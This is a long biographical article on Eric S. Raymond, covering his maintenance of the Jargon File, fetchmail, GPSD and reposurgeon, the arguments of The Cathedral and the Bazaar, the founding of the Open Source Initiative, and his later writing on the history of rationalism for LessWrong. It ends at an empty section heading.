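# Eric S. Raymond: programmer, open-source advocate and writer for the rationalist community

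## Who is Eric S. Raymond, and what software has he written and maintained?

Eric S. Raymond, often called ESR, is an American programmer and writer, born in 1957. Programmers know him for *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, his 1997 essay on how volunteers build software together over the internet, and for many programs that run on Linux and similar systems. He is also known in the rationalist community for a history of its ideas that he published on the forum LessWrong in 2021. Members of this community gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong to improve their reasoning, and many of them are concerned about AI.

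Raymond calls himself a hacker, by which he means a skilled programmer who belongs to a culture of sharing code and know-how, not someone who breaks into computers. Much of what that culture produces is free software, which users may run, study, change and share. Richard Stallman, who announced the GNU Project in 1983 to build a whole operating system of free software, defends those freedoms on ethical grounds. "Open source" is a newer name, from 1998, for largely the same software. Raymond and his allies promoted it with practical and business arguments, and he co-founded the Open Source Initiative that year to do so. Anyone can propose a change to such a program, but a maintainer decides which changes go in and when a new version comes out. Raymond has spent much of his career as a maintainer, often taking on work that other people had started and then neglected.

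### Proprietary software and the Jargon File

Raymond studied mathematics and philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, learned to program there and left without a degree, according to Poynder (2006) in *The Basement Interviews*. The first job listed in *Resume of Eric Steven Raymond* is support work at the Wharton School's computer center, starting in 1977. From 1980 to 1985 he wrote proprietary software, whose owner restricts copying and usually keeps the source code secret. At Burroughs he worked on theorem-provers and programming tools in an AI research group. At MicroCorp he co-wrote Intelliterm, a communications program for the IBM PC, and at the start-up Rabbit Software he built products that let Unix machines act as IBM mainframe terminals.

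While at Rabbit, Raymond fixed and extended an early version of the Emacs text editor for the company's programmers and sent his changes back to its maintainers. After he left in 1985 to consult and write, he contributed to GNU Emacs, Stallman's version of the editor. By his own account, he was mainly responsible for its Lisp code from December 1991 to June 1993. Poynder notes that he and Stallman disagree about how much he contributed to GNU. Cato Unbound's short biography, *Eric S. Raymond*, also credits him with code in the Python standard library and in libraries for handling images and text screens.

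Raymond first became widely known among hackers for his work on the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang. Programmers at Stanford began it in 1975, and people at MIT and elsewhere added to it. Guy Steele and several co-authors turned it into a book, *The Hacker's Dictionary*, in 1983, and then the file lay dormant. In *The Jargon File*, a long post defending his part in the project, Raymond (1991) described how he took over. He downloaded a copy in January 1990 and started adding entries as a weekend amusement. He soon doubled its size, so he telephoned Steele, who was friendly and agreed that Raymond should coordinate a revision. With contributions from others, the file grew to four times its old size, and at some point that year both men noticed that Raymond had become the maintainer. MIT Press published the result in 1991 as *The New Hacker's Dictionary*, with new editions in 1993 and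 1996. Raymond had made it a condition that the text stay free online.

Mark Crispin, one of the 1983 co-authors, accused Raymond of hijacking the file without consulting them. The quarrel was partly accidental, because Raymond had a dead email address for Crispin, who never received the drafts, and Raymond took his silence for indifference.

More seriously, Paul Dourish, a computer scientist who keeps a copy of the old file on his website, wrote that the updates "essentially destroyed what held it together." Moonspeaker's *About This Edition*, the introduction to a republished version of the old text, quotes his reasons. The original recorded the slang of people who programmed in Lisp, the favorite language of the AI laboratories, and celebrated a culture that disliked the Unix operating system, but Raymond shifted the emphasis to Unix. Dourish also thought Raymond had watered the material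 down.

The shift clearly happened. According to a notice in an early revised Jargon File, more than half of the entries came from the discussion network Usenet and from programmers who worked in C and Unix. In *Jargon File Editorial Philosophy*, a note from December 1990, Raymond called the tension between recording current usage and preserving old tradition the project's overriding problem, and pointed out that the machines of the old culture were dead.

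His fuller reply, on the Jargon File (2003) website, answers his critics from the 1970s laboratories as a group and doesn't mention Dourish. He argued that by 1991 the old text no longer represented how hackers talked, that Steele himself had sent him the 1983 book to merge in, and that anyone who wanted pure history could still get the original, which he encouraged other sites to carry. He wrote that the only criticism that really troubled him was of the Unix slant, because he agreed that it might be a problem and wasn't sure how to fix it. He asked people who hated Unix to send him entries.

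Dourish and Raymond hardly disagree about what happened to the Jargon File. Dourish valued it as a small culture's description of itself, which it could no longer be once a much larger crowd was added. Raymond wanted a dictionary of living slang, which has to follow its speakers. His reasons are good ones for writing a new dictionary but weaker ones for keeping the old name, which he defended mostly by arguing that everybody online would go on calling it the Jargon File whatever he did.

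### Fetchmail, CML2 and a book about Unix

In 1996 Raymond took over a small mail program called popclient and renamed it fetchmail. It collects a user's messages from a remote mail server and delivers them to the user's own machine. He used the project to test the way Linus Torvalds and his volunteers were developing Linux, and described the results in his 1997 essay "The Cathedral and the Bazaar".

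Between 2000 and 2002 Raymond wrote CML2 (Configuration Menu Language 2), a replacement for the system used to configure the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Before building the kernel, a user has to choose which drivers and features to include, and some choices require or exclude others. CML2 had theorem-proving built in. An old copy of Raymond's résumé still lists it as accepted for version 2.5 of the kernel, but the kernel developers rejected it. Raymond blamed "kernel list politics," referring to the developers' mailing list. Torvalds said in 2007 that the team preferred incremental changes as a matter of policy.

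Both can be true, because a policy of small steps rules out a complete replacement, and a contributor who thought he already had a yes may well see that policy as politics. In any case, the decision wasn't Raymond's, because he was not the maintainer here.

*The Art of Unix Programming* followed in September 2003. FreeTechBooks' *Eric S. Raymond* page says the book covers what Unix experts know without realizing it, and focuses more on why than on how. Raymond (2003) also released the text online under a license that lets anyone copy it unaltered, while the publisher kept the right to sell it on paper.

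### GPSD and NTPsec

A GPS receiver works out where it is and sends that information to a computer, but different receivers send it in different formats. There is a loose standard, and on top of it a pile of manufacturers' own formats, many of them poorly documented. If every map or navigation program had to cope with all of this, each would contain its own copy of the same fragile code. GPSD does the job once, for all of them. Raymond, in *GPSD*, a chapter he wrote for a book on software architecture, explained how. The central program, gpsd, runs in the background, and a position report passes through it like this:

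1. The user plugs in a receiver. A small script notifies gpsd, which adds the device to its list.
2. A map program connects to gpsd and asks for reports. Only now does gpsd open the receivers on its list.
3. Raw data arrives. A component called the packet sniffer accumulates it until it has a complete message of one of about 20 known types. Most types include a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message, so a false match is unlikely.
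4. The message goes to the driver for its type, a piece of code that extracts the time, position and velocity.
5. When the receiver has finished a group of messages, gpsd writes the results as a single report in JSON, a common text format with labeled fields, and sends it to every program that has asked.

The map program gets the same kind of report whatever the receiver, and the user doesn't have to configure anything.

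Remco Treffkorn started GPSD in 1995, according to the project's published history, and by 2004 its maintainers had left the code untouched for years at a time. In August 2004 Raymond ran into a minor problem with it while trying out a new receiver. He spent about a week reorganizing the code, documenting it and adding features, then moved the project to a new home with the approval of all three existing maintainers. Early in 2005 he added the packet sniffer, separated the drivers from the rest of the code and removed the old configuration options. Other developers then joined, and two of them, Chris Kuethe and Gary Miller, could issue releases from October 2006.

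Raymond showed how he saw a maintainer's job when he refused a user's request that GPSD support a receiver whose checksums could be wrong whenever it had no position fix. He could have stopped verifying checksums for that format, but that would have let corrupt data through. He could also have added a switch for users to name their receiver type by hand, but he expected this to make developers lazy about automatic detection and to lead to more switches, each a chore for users and for anyone writing programs that relied on GPSD.

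He was also frank about mistakes. In gpsd's original protocol, each command that other programs sent to it was a single letter. A program sent "P" and got back something like "P -75.32 40.05", a longitude and a latitude. The developers ran out of letters. A worse flaw was that programs often asked for a position without asking when the receiver had measured it, so they could show the user an outdated one. The developers knew by 2006 that the design was inadequate, but Raymond's JSON-based replacement came only in 2009.

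By 2011 GPSD ran on smartphones, robot submarines and the M1 Abrams tank. Raymond wrote that July that the bug tracker was empty and that the project had shipped no crash bug in six years. He credited tests that replayed recordings from over seventy sensors, and a rule that gpsd must never request additional memory while running, which removes a notorious source of errors in C. These are his own figures for one moment, and an empty bug tracker can't rule out unreported bugs. Debian's *stable changelog* records repairs for two security flaws catalogued in 2025, which don't refute his count. Both were in code that reads incoming data, one of them in the packet sniffer's source file.

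After 11 years, Raymond began to step back from GPSD. In *Apologies for my absence, and how GPSD can go forward* (October 2015), he told its users that another project had absorbed his attention, and he gave Miller authority over decisions and releases in his absence. The other project was NTPsec, a hardened replacement for the software that sets computers' clocks over the internet. NTPsec had hired him as technical lead some months earlier, partly because of his work on GPSD, and he was now mainly responsible for its coding and technical planning. In *Thank you, everyone, for stepping up* (March 2016), he praised the other GPSD developers for managing without his constant attention. In June 2017 the Internet Civil Engineering Institute took GPSD on as a supported project. Raymond advertised for a project manager in *GPSD is now an ICEI project; we're seeking a release manager* (2017), because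 the institute did not want GPSD and NTPsec to depend on him and Miller forever.

### Reposurgeon and the history of GCC

Programmers keep the history of a program in a version-control system, which stores every change, called a commit, along with its author and date. When developers move a project from an older system such as Subversion to Git, now the usual choice, they want to keep its history. This is hard because the systems represent history differently. For instance, Git marks a particular version with a label called a tag. Subversion users do this by copying a directory, which creates a commit that would be useless in Git.

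Raymond wrote reposurgeon for this work. It loads an entire history as a graph of linked commits. The operator writes a script to edit the graph, runs it, inspects the result, then corrects the script and runs it again. Kyle Cordes, a programmer who has carried out many such moves, wrote in *Reposurgeon, for high fidelity source control system migration* that it came closer than any rival to solving the whole problem.

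Reposurgeon's hardest test was GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, whose history held about 280,000 commits and traces of two version-control systems older than Subversion. In *I have completed a full conversion* (2015), Raymond reported that the first full trial took around 36 hours and added, "This is gonna be a long epic." In 2018 a test run overflowed the 64 gigabytes of memory in his custom-built computer, he wrote in *Good news, bad news on the repository conversion*. He decided to translate reposurgeon from Python into Go, a faster language. Raymond (2018) warned that this could take many months and asked whether GCC should instead convert only its current code and keep the old history as an archive. In *Reposurgeon status* (2019), he reported that the translation was in its last stages in September 2019.

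By then GCC's developers had agreed to move to Git. *Moving to Git*, their planning page, compared reposurgeon with an existing automatic mirror and a set of scripts by Maxim Kuvyrkov. Reposurgeon could handle odd commits with special rules, but the Python version was very slow and had a critical bug, and the Go version wasn't finished. On December 24 Raymond declared it ready in *The new Subversion reader in reposurgeon is complete for GCC purposes* (2019), but cautioned that the history was too large for anyone to check every revision.

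Kuvyrkov objected on January 10, 2020, the day before the switch. He had compared the two conversions of a branch belonging to the company Red Hat. A developer had copied two changes into it from an older branch, but reposurgeon had treated this as a full merge and attached the older branch's entire history. The error then spread to later branches. Kuvyrkov (2020) called the result incorrect and suspected similar problems elsewhere, though he hadn't looked. He also asked where the community had agreed to use reposurgeon. But several leading developers had said they preferred it, or would accept whatever Joseph Myers, the GCC developer running the conversion, thought was good.

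Myers went ahead, freezing the old repository on January 11 and putting the new one in place later that day. He first checked, among other things, that the tips of the branches matched Subversion (*git conversion in progress*, 2020). That check is good evidence that the code came through intact, but it can't catch the kind of error Kuvyrkov described, since two different histories can end in identical files.

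Raymond described the conversion in *Edition 60* (2020) of Git Rev News, a newsletter for Git users. He called it the largest and most complex ever performed on an open-source project, and said that no other available tool could have done it in practice. The second claim is too strong, because Kuvyrkov had a complete conversion of the main branches and tags that GCC's developers had treated as a serious candidate. Raymond credited Myers with the many hours spent finding and repairing misplaced branches. He argued that someone who knows the project from inside should do that work, and that his own part was to build a tool such a person could learn.

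GPSD, at least, is still in active use. Debian's *testing changelog* (2026) records security fixes to one of GPSD's diagnostic tools on July 25, 2026. It is unclear which programs Raymond himself still works on in 2026.

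## What did The Cathedral and the Bazaar argue, and how did it lead to the Open Source Initiative?

Raymond used to think that volunteers could write good small programs, but that something as large as an operating system had to be built like a cathedral, by a small group of experts who worked in private and released nothing until it was ready. In 1993 he came across Linux, which thousands of part-time programmers were building over the internet, and it worked well. Torvalds took contributions from almost anyone and, in the early days, sometimes released more than one new version in a day. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) compared this process to "a great babbling bazaar" and tried to explain why it didn't fall apart.

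Raymond first gave the essay as a talk at Linux Kongress, a developers' conference in Würzburg, Germany, on May 21, 1997, according to the revision history on his site. Some accounts give the date as May 27, but the conference ran from May 21 to 23. He revised the text until 2000, when he added his most careful explanation of how having many testers helps find a bug.

### Fetchmail as an experiment

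Raymond used popclient to test whether Torvalds's methods would work for anyone else. In June 1996 he sent some improvements to its author, Carl Harris, who had lost interest and handed him the program. From then on Raymond almost never went ten days without releasing a new version, and in busy periods he released one every day. He added everyone who wrote to him about the program to a list of testers, sent them chatty announcements, asked their opinion on design decisions and praised them when they sent fixes.

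The most useful contribution came from a user, Harry Hochheiser. After fetching mail, popclient delivered it itself, for example by writing it to a mailbox file. It therefore had to account for where the user's mailbox was and whether the operating system could lock the file during writing. If the disk filled up, the user lost mail. Hochheiser sent Raymond rough code that instead handed each message to the mail server already running on the user's machine, using SMTP, the standard protocol for passing mail between computers. The local server then delivered the message like any other.

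Raymond realized that popclient was doing a job that another program already did better. He made Hochheiser's method the default. He hesitated to remove the other delivery options because long-time users depended on them, but he eventually did. This removed the ugliest code and made the program much easier to configure. A full disk also no longer caused mail to be lost, because a mail server doesn't accept a message until it has somewhere to put it. The program now had a design of its own, so he renamed it fetchmail.

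By November 2000 the testers' list had 287 members, and Raymond counted about 800 people who had contributed in some way. This is decent evidence that someone other than Torvalds could make the methods work. But it was a single project with nothing to compare it to, and Raymond was testing his own theory. He was also unusually good at attracting helpers. In the essay he describes himself as an extrovert with some of the instincts of a stand-up comic, and he thinks this mattered. The essay is famous for a claim about bugs, but Hochheiser's contribution mainly shows that users can have good ideas about design.

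### Why more testers should make bugs easier to fix

Raymond called that claim Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A bug is shallow to someone who can quickly see what is wrong. His longer version is that, with enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon pin down almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to somebody. Torvalds pointed out that the person who finds the problem is often not the one who sees how to fix it, and that finding it is harder.

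Suppose a memory-handling error makes a program crash on one machine and print garbage on another. Each symptom leads back to the error by a different route, and nobody can tell in advance which routes are short. A lone programmer picks one and may lose a week on it. If many people try different routes at the same time, one of them will probably find a short one. Raymond gives no formula, but if each of 100 testers independently has a 2% chance of finding a short route, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

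Testers are more useful when they can read the source code, because they may report which variable overflowed and when, rather than just that the program crashed, as users without the source typically do. Frequent releases help too, because once a fix is out, everyone else can stop hunting for that bug. But frequent releases also give users buggier software, so Torvalds numbered his versions to let cautious users stay with a stable one.

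All this seemed to conflict with Brooks's law, named after Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. Brooks observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The work programmers do grows in proportion to their number, n, but the number of pairs who may need to coordinate is n(n − 1)/2, which is 4,950 for a hundred programmers.

Raymond replied that Brooks had assumed everybody must talk to everybody. In an open-source project, one to three core developers usually coordinate closely, while the rest work separately and send their reports and fixes to the core. If 97 outsiders each deal with one member of a core of three, there are only 100 lines of communication.

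That seems right for debugging, which people can do separately. It's less convincing for design, where one person's decision affects everyone else's work, and Raymond largely conceded this. He wrote that a project can't begin in bazaar style, because contributors need something that already runs and looks promising. Linux had Unix to imitate, and fetchmail had popclient. The core developers also have to deal with what outsiders send, so their attention can still run short.

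Two later essays filled gaps in this account. "Homesteading the Noosphere" is about why volunteers contribute. According to the summary on Raymond's page for the book, hackers live in a gift culture, where they compete for their peers' respect by giving work away. Their customs about project ownership protect that respect. A hacker can own a project by founding it, receiving it from the previous owner or adopting it after the owner has abandoned it, and others disapprove of anyone who removes a contributor's name from the credits. In "The Magic Cauldron", which is about money, Raymond argued that companies write most software to use rather than to sell, so they often lose little by sharing it and gain other people's improvements. They can also sell support, or hardware that the free program makes more useful.

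### Does Linus's law hold?

Raymond's main evidence for the law was Linux. He argued that if the law were false, a system that complex, changed by so many people, should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. But Linux may have survived for other reasons, such as Torvalds's judgment or the decades of Unix design behind it.

Nikolai Bezroukov made this kind of objection in two papers in the online journal First Monday. Bezroukov (1999), in *Open source software development as a special type of academic research*, argued that open source works much like science and that the bazaar model is too simple. He also called Raymond's view a variant of "vulgar Marxist" thinking, which Raymond, a libertarian, objected to. Raymond (1999), in *A Response to Nikolai Bezroukov*, dismissed the paper as an attack on a straw man. He correctly pointed out that he had compared open source to a free market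 and had never said that all open-source projects use the bazaar model.

The second paper, which came out a month after this reply, was a more serious challenge. Bezroukov (1999), in *A second look at the Cathedral and the Bazaar*, distinguished between coding slips, errors of logic and flaws in a program's architecture. Extra readers may catch a slip, but no number of small repairs will fix a bad architecture. He added that talented programmers would rather write their own code than debug someone else's, so a complex project will never have enough eyeballs. He also noted that Torvalds had the final say over every change to the Linux kernel, which he thought was more like a cathedral. Raymond's model allows for a powerful core, so this last objection is easier to answer than the other two.

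The law was publicly tested in April 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypted traffic for much of the web. An attacker could send a computer a short message to repeat and overstate the message's length. OpenSSL didn't check the length, so it sent back the message plus whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords. The bug had been in public code for about two years. It affected around 18% of encrypted websites, according to Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, which called it a turning point for Linus's law. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove Open Source Is Safer*, rated it 11 on a scale of 1 to 10.

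Raymond answered on his blog that critics were giving too much weight to the bug they could see. He argued that closed software probably hid worse ones, and gave the software inside home internet routers as an example. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that having many reviewers exposes serious bugs, because open software could be safer than closed software even if its reviewers regularly missed them.

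A better defense of Linus's law is that hardly anyone had been checking OpenSSL. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, said of such cases that "the eyeballs weren't really looking." But if every surviving bug is taken as proof that too few people were looking, nothing could count against the law. Testing it requires measuring how many people reviewed the code, separately from whether bugs survived.

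A few researchers have tried. Meneely and Williams (2009) used version-control logs to count the developers who had changed each file in the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel, then checked which files had known security flaws. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a flaw as the rest. This doesn't necessarily refute Raymond, because people who change code aren't the same as people who check it, and large, busy files tend to have both more developers and more mistakes.

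Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014), in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, addressed the question more directly by counting reviewers. They analyzed about 159,000 code reviews and 667 security flaws that had reached users of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Files with more reviewers were more likely to have flaws, even after allowing for file size, but files were less likely to have them if the reviewers had previously helped to review fixes for security flaws. The study suggests that reviewers' experience matters more than their number. It doesn't prove that extra reviewers do harm, because developers may ask for more of them when code looks risky.

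Some evidence supports Raymond. Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson found that Google's popular open-source projects had a 27% higher rate of bug-fixing changes than its less popular ones. They doubted that Google writes worse code for its popular projects, so the likely explanation is that more users find more bugs. The law is probably a decent rule of thumb for ordinary bugs in popular programs, since users run into them while working, but a security flaw like Heartbleed causes no trouble until somebody with the right skills looks for it.

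### Netscape and a new name

The essay's most important readers were at Netscape, and they read it before any of this evidence existed. The company, whose web browser was losing ground to Microsoft's, announced on January 22, 1998, that it would release the browser's source code. Raymond's *Epilog* to the essay quotes an email from Eric Hahn, Netscape's chief technology officer, calling Raymond's writings "fundamental inspirations to our decision." Salon (1998) also reported that company officials said his arguments had swayed them.

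Frank Hecker, who wrote the internal paper arguing for the release, gave the essay less credit. He said people at Netscape were already discussing the idea, and the essay mainly helped by showing that an outsider agreed. This is probably closer to the truth, since Hahn was writing a thank-you note and Netscape had strong business reasons of its own. *The Revenge of the Hackers* (Raymond, 1999) explained that Netscape earned much more from server software than from its browser. If Microsoft controlled the browser market, it could change the web's protocols so that only its own servers worked properly.

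Raymond offered Netscape his help and flew to California in early February to work on its license and strategy. He feared that if the release failed, businesses would ignore hackers for another decade. He and his allies decided that they needed a marketing campaign and that "free software" was a bad name for what they were promoting.

Christine Peterson came up with the term "open source." She was executive director of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology and AI think tank where Raymond was based during his visit. Peterson (2018), in *How I coined the term 'open source'*, recalled that she didn't think the programmers would listen to her, so she let an ally, the Linux programmer Todd Anderson, introduce the term at a strategy meeting at the company VA Research. He used it in passing while talking about something else. A few minutes later another person used it, apparently without noticing.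 Near the end of the meeting Raymond listed it as one of three options, along with "free software" and "sourceware," and backed it.

Raymond's early history of the campaign listed Peterson as present but didn't credit her with the term. She blamed herself for not telling him, and he corrected the history after Anderson explained. A comment under her article, evidently by Raymond, endorses her account in full. Peterson dates the meeting to February 5, while both Raymond and the Open Source Initiative (2006) give February 3. Another commenter pointed out that the company Caldera had used "open source code" in a 1996 announcement, so Peterson may not have been the first to apply the phrase to software, though her suggestion is the one that caught on.

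Raymond and Bruce Perens, a leading developer of the Linux distribution Debian, founded the Open Source Initiative later that month, with Raymond as president. It needed a test for which licenses counted as open source, so Perens removed the references to Debian from guidelines he had drafted for that project. The organization has used the resulting Open Source Definition to approve licenses ever since.

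Raymond made himself the campaign's public face. Engineers had spent years failing to persuade their bosses, so he focused on the executives of the largest companies and the newspapers they read. By his own estimate, about a third of the articles on Linux and open source over the next ten months quoted him. He wrote that some hackers called him "an evil egotist." After the database companies Oracle and Informix announced support for Linux in July, he stopped worrying that Netscape would be left on its own.

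Netscape's project, Mozilla, was a disappointment at first. For more than a year, nobody could build the browser from source without a license for a proprietary library, so outsiders had nothing they could easily run and improve. Raymond admitted that this broke a basic rule of the bazaar. Mozilla took two and a half years to produce a browser fit for everyday use.

Microsoft unintentionally helped the campaign. In the fall of 1998, somebody leaked Raymond an internal Microsoft memo on open source, which he published with his own comments. He called this memo and others that followed the Halloween Documents, after the date. They showed that Microsoft privately saw Linux as a serious competitor. The first memo also contained the shrewd criticism that a loosely organized crowd works best when it has a known target, so open source might struggle once it had caught up with Unix. Raymond disagreed,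 but the criticism fits his own view that a bazaar needs something to start from.

### The quarrel with Stallman and Raymond's exit

Peterson wanted to drop the term "free software" only because newcomers thought "free" referred to the price. Raymond agreed, but he thought the term did far more damage by making executives think of communism and hostility to intellectual property. He knew this association was unfair to Stallman's Free Software Foundation, but said that didn't matter because the campaign had to deal with what executives believed.

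In a 1999 essay, "Shut Up and Show Them the Code," Raymond argued that Stallman's moral language failed because it persuaded nobody, "not because his principles are wrong." He wanted advocates to talk about reliability and cost instead.

Stallman replied in "Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software" that such arguments persuade people of the wrong thing. If a company offers a proprietary program that works extremely well, someone who cares only about quality will be surprised and then ask for a copy, while someone who cares about freedom will turn it down. Stallman thought that users who never learn to value their freedom will eventually give it up for convenience.

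Raymond was probably right about what would win over companies, but Stallman identified a real drawback, and the two disagreed about ethics as well as tactics. In 2008 Raymond wrote that the terms on which a programmer sells a program are nobody's business except the customer's. He made clear in the same essay that he hated proprietary software, but unlike Stallman, he wouldn't call selling it wrong.

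Raymond had never meant to run the Open Source Initiative for long, and he stepped down as president in February 2005. In early 2020, some programmers were promoting licenses that would forbid uses they considered unethical. The Open Source Definition rules these out because its fifth and sixth clauses bar licenses from discriminating against groups of people or fields of activity. Raymond attacked the idea on the organization's mailing lists, and the organization removed him from two of them, saying his posts had violated its code of conduct.

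In a blog post called "The Right to Be Rude," Raymond wrote that the organization had thrown him out for defending the two clauses too forcefully. The accounts are compatible, since the organization objected to how he argued and he more or less admitted the rudeness in his title. The two sides disagreed about whether someone defending the organization's founding rules should be allowed to be rude.

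## How did he come to write for the rationalist community?

At the end of March 2021, about a year after the Open Source Initiative removed him from two of its mailing lists, Raymond published *Rationalism before the Sequences*, a history of rationalist thinking, on LessWrong. The Sequences, the rationalist community's founding texts, are a long series of essays on reasoning that Yudkowsky wrote mainly between 2006 and 2009. Raymond already knew Yudkowsky. Raymond (2021) recalled that they had first met on an email list, though he had forgotten their exchanges there until he came across them while researching his history. In 2005 Yudkowsky sent him a book manuscript to review, which covered some of the topics of the Sequences.

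A few years after the manuscript, he read "The Twelve Virtues of Rationality," a short essay by Yudkowsky that he thought much bolder. He admired its clarity and courage, but he kept noticing allusions to books he knew well, which gave him the subject of his history.

### Was he an Extropian?

Raymond doesn't name the email list. An obvious guess is the one run by the Extropians, a largely libertarian group of the 1990s that hoped to extend human life and abilities through technology. Raymond, a libertarian programmer who loved science fiction, would have fitted in. The Extropians met mostly by email, and *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) calls their list hugely active. *Re: Skeptics Take on the Extropian Concept* (Yudkowsky, 1998) describes them as a distinct culture with its own rules, art and terminology.

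There is very little evidence that Raymond was on the Extropians list. In *Eric S. Raymond—Me and Less Wrong*, a LessWrong discussion of one of his blog posts, a commenter remembered him from a small list for admirers of the egoist philosopher Max Stirner. The commenter was certain that Raymond had also been on another list, Libernet, but wrote only "Maybe Extropians?" about the third.

Raymond may have been a member of the Extropians' list even if its archives don't show it, because the list was once open only to paying members and nobody archived its early days, as Yudkowsky learned in *Re: Nextropians* (1999). This gap matters less to where the two men met. Yudkowsky had thought the list began in 1996, so he probably joined after the archiving started, and an exchange between them there should have survived. Without one, or a statement from either man, there is no good reason to call Raymond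 an Extropian. The evidence shows only that he and Yudkowsky corresponded, knew some of the same people and had read many of the same books.

### Dancing with the Gods

Raymond was interested in rationality long before the Sequences. *Dancing With The Gods* (Raymond, 1995) describes how he rejected religion as a boy, had a series of mystical experiences as a student and became a priest in Wicca, a neopagan religion. He took the gods to be what Carl Jung called archetypes, patterns that all human minds share, rather than beings that exist outside people's heads. He compared rituals to programs written in a symbolic language that the unconscious understands. On this view, psychology can explain the experience correctly, but people can only have it by taking part in the ritual on its own terms.

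He later wrote on LessWrong that he had intended the essay to be rationalist in the strictest Yudkowskian sense, though the movement was still seven years away. If the page's date of July 1995 is right, the gap was closer to eleven years. His description is about half right. In the essay, he rejects faith and the supernatural, and tries to explain strange experiences without denying that people have them. But he also claims that healing and divination work, by ordinary psychological means, and his main evidence is his own experiences and those of the people around him.

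The essay is better evidence of what he had been reading. In it, Raymond credits the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and General Semantics, a system for clearer thinking that Alfred Korzybski developed in the 1930s, with teaching him to value evidence and logic. He also praises Zen Buddhism for stripping away illusions. So he didn't invent these influences in 2021 to match Yudkowsky's.

### From ally to contributor

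For years he stayed at the edge of the community. On his blog, Armed and Dangerous, he called himself a "fellow-traveler and ally" of the culture around LessWrong, but "not really part of it nor particularly wishing to be." *All of Eric Raymond's Comments + Replies*, the forum's collection of his posts, includes a comment in which he admitted he hadn't followed LessWrong closely. He had mostly known some of its key people, notably Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander. But one commenter thought they had first found the Sequences through him, and another credited him with introducing them to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel.

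The earliest comment in the collection is an attack on *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017), a post about disagreement. Lewis argued that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of anyone equally well placed to judge, which in practice means almost always deferring to the experts. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak. Beatrice, who is just as good at identifying trees and has heard all his arguments, is only 40% sure. A stranger who knew nothing else should settle on 60%. Lewis thought Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because neither has any reason to think the other is more likely to be wrong.

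Raymond called this "utterly horrible advice" and linked to a longer reply on his blog, "Against modesty, and for the Fischer set." Lewis answered that Raymond might have liked the post more if he had looked at the part on how communities benefit from people who strike out on their own. Lewis wanted those people to pursue their unpopular ideas while deferring to the experts on whether the ideas were true.

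This is coherent, but the oak example makes modesty look easier than it is. Adam has to know that Beatrice is competent, honest and judging for herself, and as another commenter pointed out, people can rarely verify this. For unsolved problems, Raymond also advised paying attention to other people, but in order to work out what they have probably tried and then try something else. If those approaches worked, somebody would already have succeeded.

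Before writing his history, Raymond asked in a short post whether anyone would want to read about "Rationality Before The Sequences." Several people did. One hoped for a survey of comparable movements and what had become of them, but Raymond said he couldn't provide that. The last group he considered really comparable was the one around Korzybski. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, gave him links to Yudkowsky's book recommendations, which Raymond hadn't seen. Raymond wrote that the recommendations made him laugh, because they contained nearly all of the two dozen or so sources he had expected.

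### What the four sources supplied

Raymond is about 20 years older than Yudkowsky. He claimed that each of them had independently built a way of thinking from much the same materials, because not much else was available. He thought dozens or even hundreds of others had done the same. He didn't claim to have influenced Yudkowsky, and he warned that it would be "stupidly reductive" to treat the essay as an account of where Yudkowsky got his ideas.

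General Semantics is best known for the maxim "the map is not the territory." A description always leaves things out, and changing it doesn't change the world. Korzybski wanted people to make a habit of noticing this. He was especially wary of the word "is" when it seems to equate two different things. "That man is a liar" treats a person as if he were the label, whereas "he lied to me on Tuesday" reports something he did. Raymond found this the first really usable advice on thinking that he had come across, but he thought Korzybski was a terrible writer and that some of his ideas had aged badly. He had considered rewriting General Semantics for modern readers, until he read the Sequences and found that Yudkowsky had already done most of the job.

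Raymond credited analytic philosophy with the idea that a puzzle may be caused by a flaw in our language rather than by something mysterious in the world. People can argue for hours about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, but they have nothing left to argue about once they separate vibrations in the air from the experience of hearing. Raymond also traced to this tradition the view that a true belief is one that predicts what we will observe. Yudkowsky told Raymond that he had picked up these ideas secondhand and had never read what Raymond considered the core texts, such as C. S. Peirce's "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878).

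Raymond had avoided the word "rationalist" because in the history of philosophy it means someone who trusts pure deduction over observation. Strictly speaking, he wrote, Yudkowsky's followers are skeptical empiricists.

Science fiction first made him want to do all this. In Robert Heinlein's "Gulf" (1949), a spy stumbles on a secret group who call themselves Homo Novis, or "new man." They are ordinary humans who have trained themselves to think better, partly by learning an invented language, and they expect one another to stay rational when hungry, exhausted or in combat. Raymond read the story around 1971 and wanted to be worthy of joining them. Yudkowsky also knew "Gulf" but was more excited by A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, which came from the same period and, like "Gulf," was influenced by General Semantics. Raymond distinguished such stories from ones about uploading minds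 to computers, which gave readers nothing to practice.

Zen contributed a style of writing. "The Twelve Virtues" has the line "If you speak overmuch of the Way you will not attain it." Raymond took this to mean that rationality is the habit of handling evidence well, not knowing a lot about rationality or sounding clever. When a reader doubted that Zen was a central theme of the Sequences, Raymond agreed and called it a recurring rhetorical device.

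He also made the stronger claim that Zen rhetoric and meditation "program the brain" for skepticism, and supported it with little more than his own experience and that of people like him. He argued in part that Buddhists had been refining their techniques for more than three thousand years, but Buddhism is only about 2,500 years old.

### How good is his evidence?

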